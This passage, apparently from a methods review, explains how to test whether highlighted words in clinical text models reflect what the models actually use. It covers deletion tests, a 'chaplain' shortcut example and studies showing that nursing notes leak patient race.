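| What clinicians see | Correct when the model is right (of 80) | Correct when the model is wrong (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Prediction and highlights | 77 | 6 | 83 |

Total accuracy rises slightly in this invented example, but clinicians now correct only 6 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured appropriate reliance among ten sonographers who estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Similar measures would suit studies of text.

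A study that uses a separate program to produce the highlights must also make sure they don't favor the model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a language model highlighted relevant sentences in the cited documents without being given the system's answer. That is sensible for a reading aid, but such highlights can't show why the system chose its answer.

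Finally, the same highlights should go through a deletion test on the same notes. The best result is that clinicians like the highlighted words and deleting them changes the prediction more than deleting random words does. If clinicians like them but deleting them has no effect, a hospital shouldn't present them as the model's reasons.

### When the model and the clinicians disagree

If a model highlights a word that no clinician marked, the model may rely on a shortcut, the explanation may be wrong about what the model uses, or the clinicians may have overlooked a useful sign.

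Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days and the display highlights "chaplain". The first step is to remove every mention of the chaplain from the notes and, separately for comparison, other equally common words. If the predicted probability hardly changes in either case, the explanation is probably wrong. One should also remove related phrases such as "last rites" before drawing that conclusion, since repeated evidence can hide a word's influence. A second attribution method and a few models trained with other random seeds would help show whether the highlight was an accident.

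If the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.41 without the chaplain and stays at 0.61 in the comparison, the model uses the word. Either the model has learned a shortcut, or the clinicians forgot to mark the word. One can ask clinicians who haven't seen the model's output whether a chaplain's visit tells them anything about a patient's outlook. Many might say yes, because staff may call a chaplain when a patient is dying. But the word reflects what the staff already believe, and in a hospital where the chaplain visits everyone, it would not indicate a patient's outlook. Testing the model on notes from such a hospital would reveal the problem. If a word still predicts death there and clinicians can give a medical reason for it, they more likely forgot to mark it.

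Words that only the clinicians chose need a different test. BERT's list for strokes lacked "cva", but the model may still recognize the abbreviation. Most orders containing "cva" may also say "stroke", so the abbreviation would add little. Talebi and colleagues also expanded acronyms when they prepared the data, which may have made "cva" rare. To find out, one could replace "stroke" with "cva" in some orders and see whether the model still picks the same protocol. If the prediction changes, the radiologist has found a real weakness. Otherwise, the averaged list was a poor guide to the words the model can recognize.

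Clinicians may leave relevant words off their lists. Invented notes can avoid this problem because their writers decide which words should matter. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* used short triage descriptions that contained both real danger signs and planted words that were alarming but irrelevant. The planted words made up 12% to 19% of the top-ranked words, compared with about 25% for a random ranking. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only correct predictions, so it excludes cases where the planted words may have misled the model.

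Clinicians can also agree with highlighted words that reflect a shortcut, because they don't always recognize one. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to tell Black patients from white patients. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 on the MIMIC-III notes. When 42 physicians read ten of these notes, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and they hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.05).

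Some of the words most predictive of race look entirely clinical. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were all associated with white patients, perhaps because nurses are less likely to notice or record these signs on darker skin. If a model for bleeding risk highlighted "bruising", a physician would find it sensible and have no reason to suspect that the word also carries information about race.

Blacklisting the words that predict race doesn't stop a model from predicting it. After Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC was still 0.73. Inserting text can reveal more than reading the highlighted words. In one test, they added a sentence describing the patient's family as "loving and caring" to a note about a Black patient, and a BERT-style model changed its prediction to white.

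They also simulated a treatment that doctors gave less often to Black patients than to white patients with the same need. A model trained on these decisions reproduced part of the gap, even when the notes didn't mention race. When the gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10. A hospital can detect such a gap without recognizing the words responsible, by comparing the model's recommendations for Black and white patients who have the same need.
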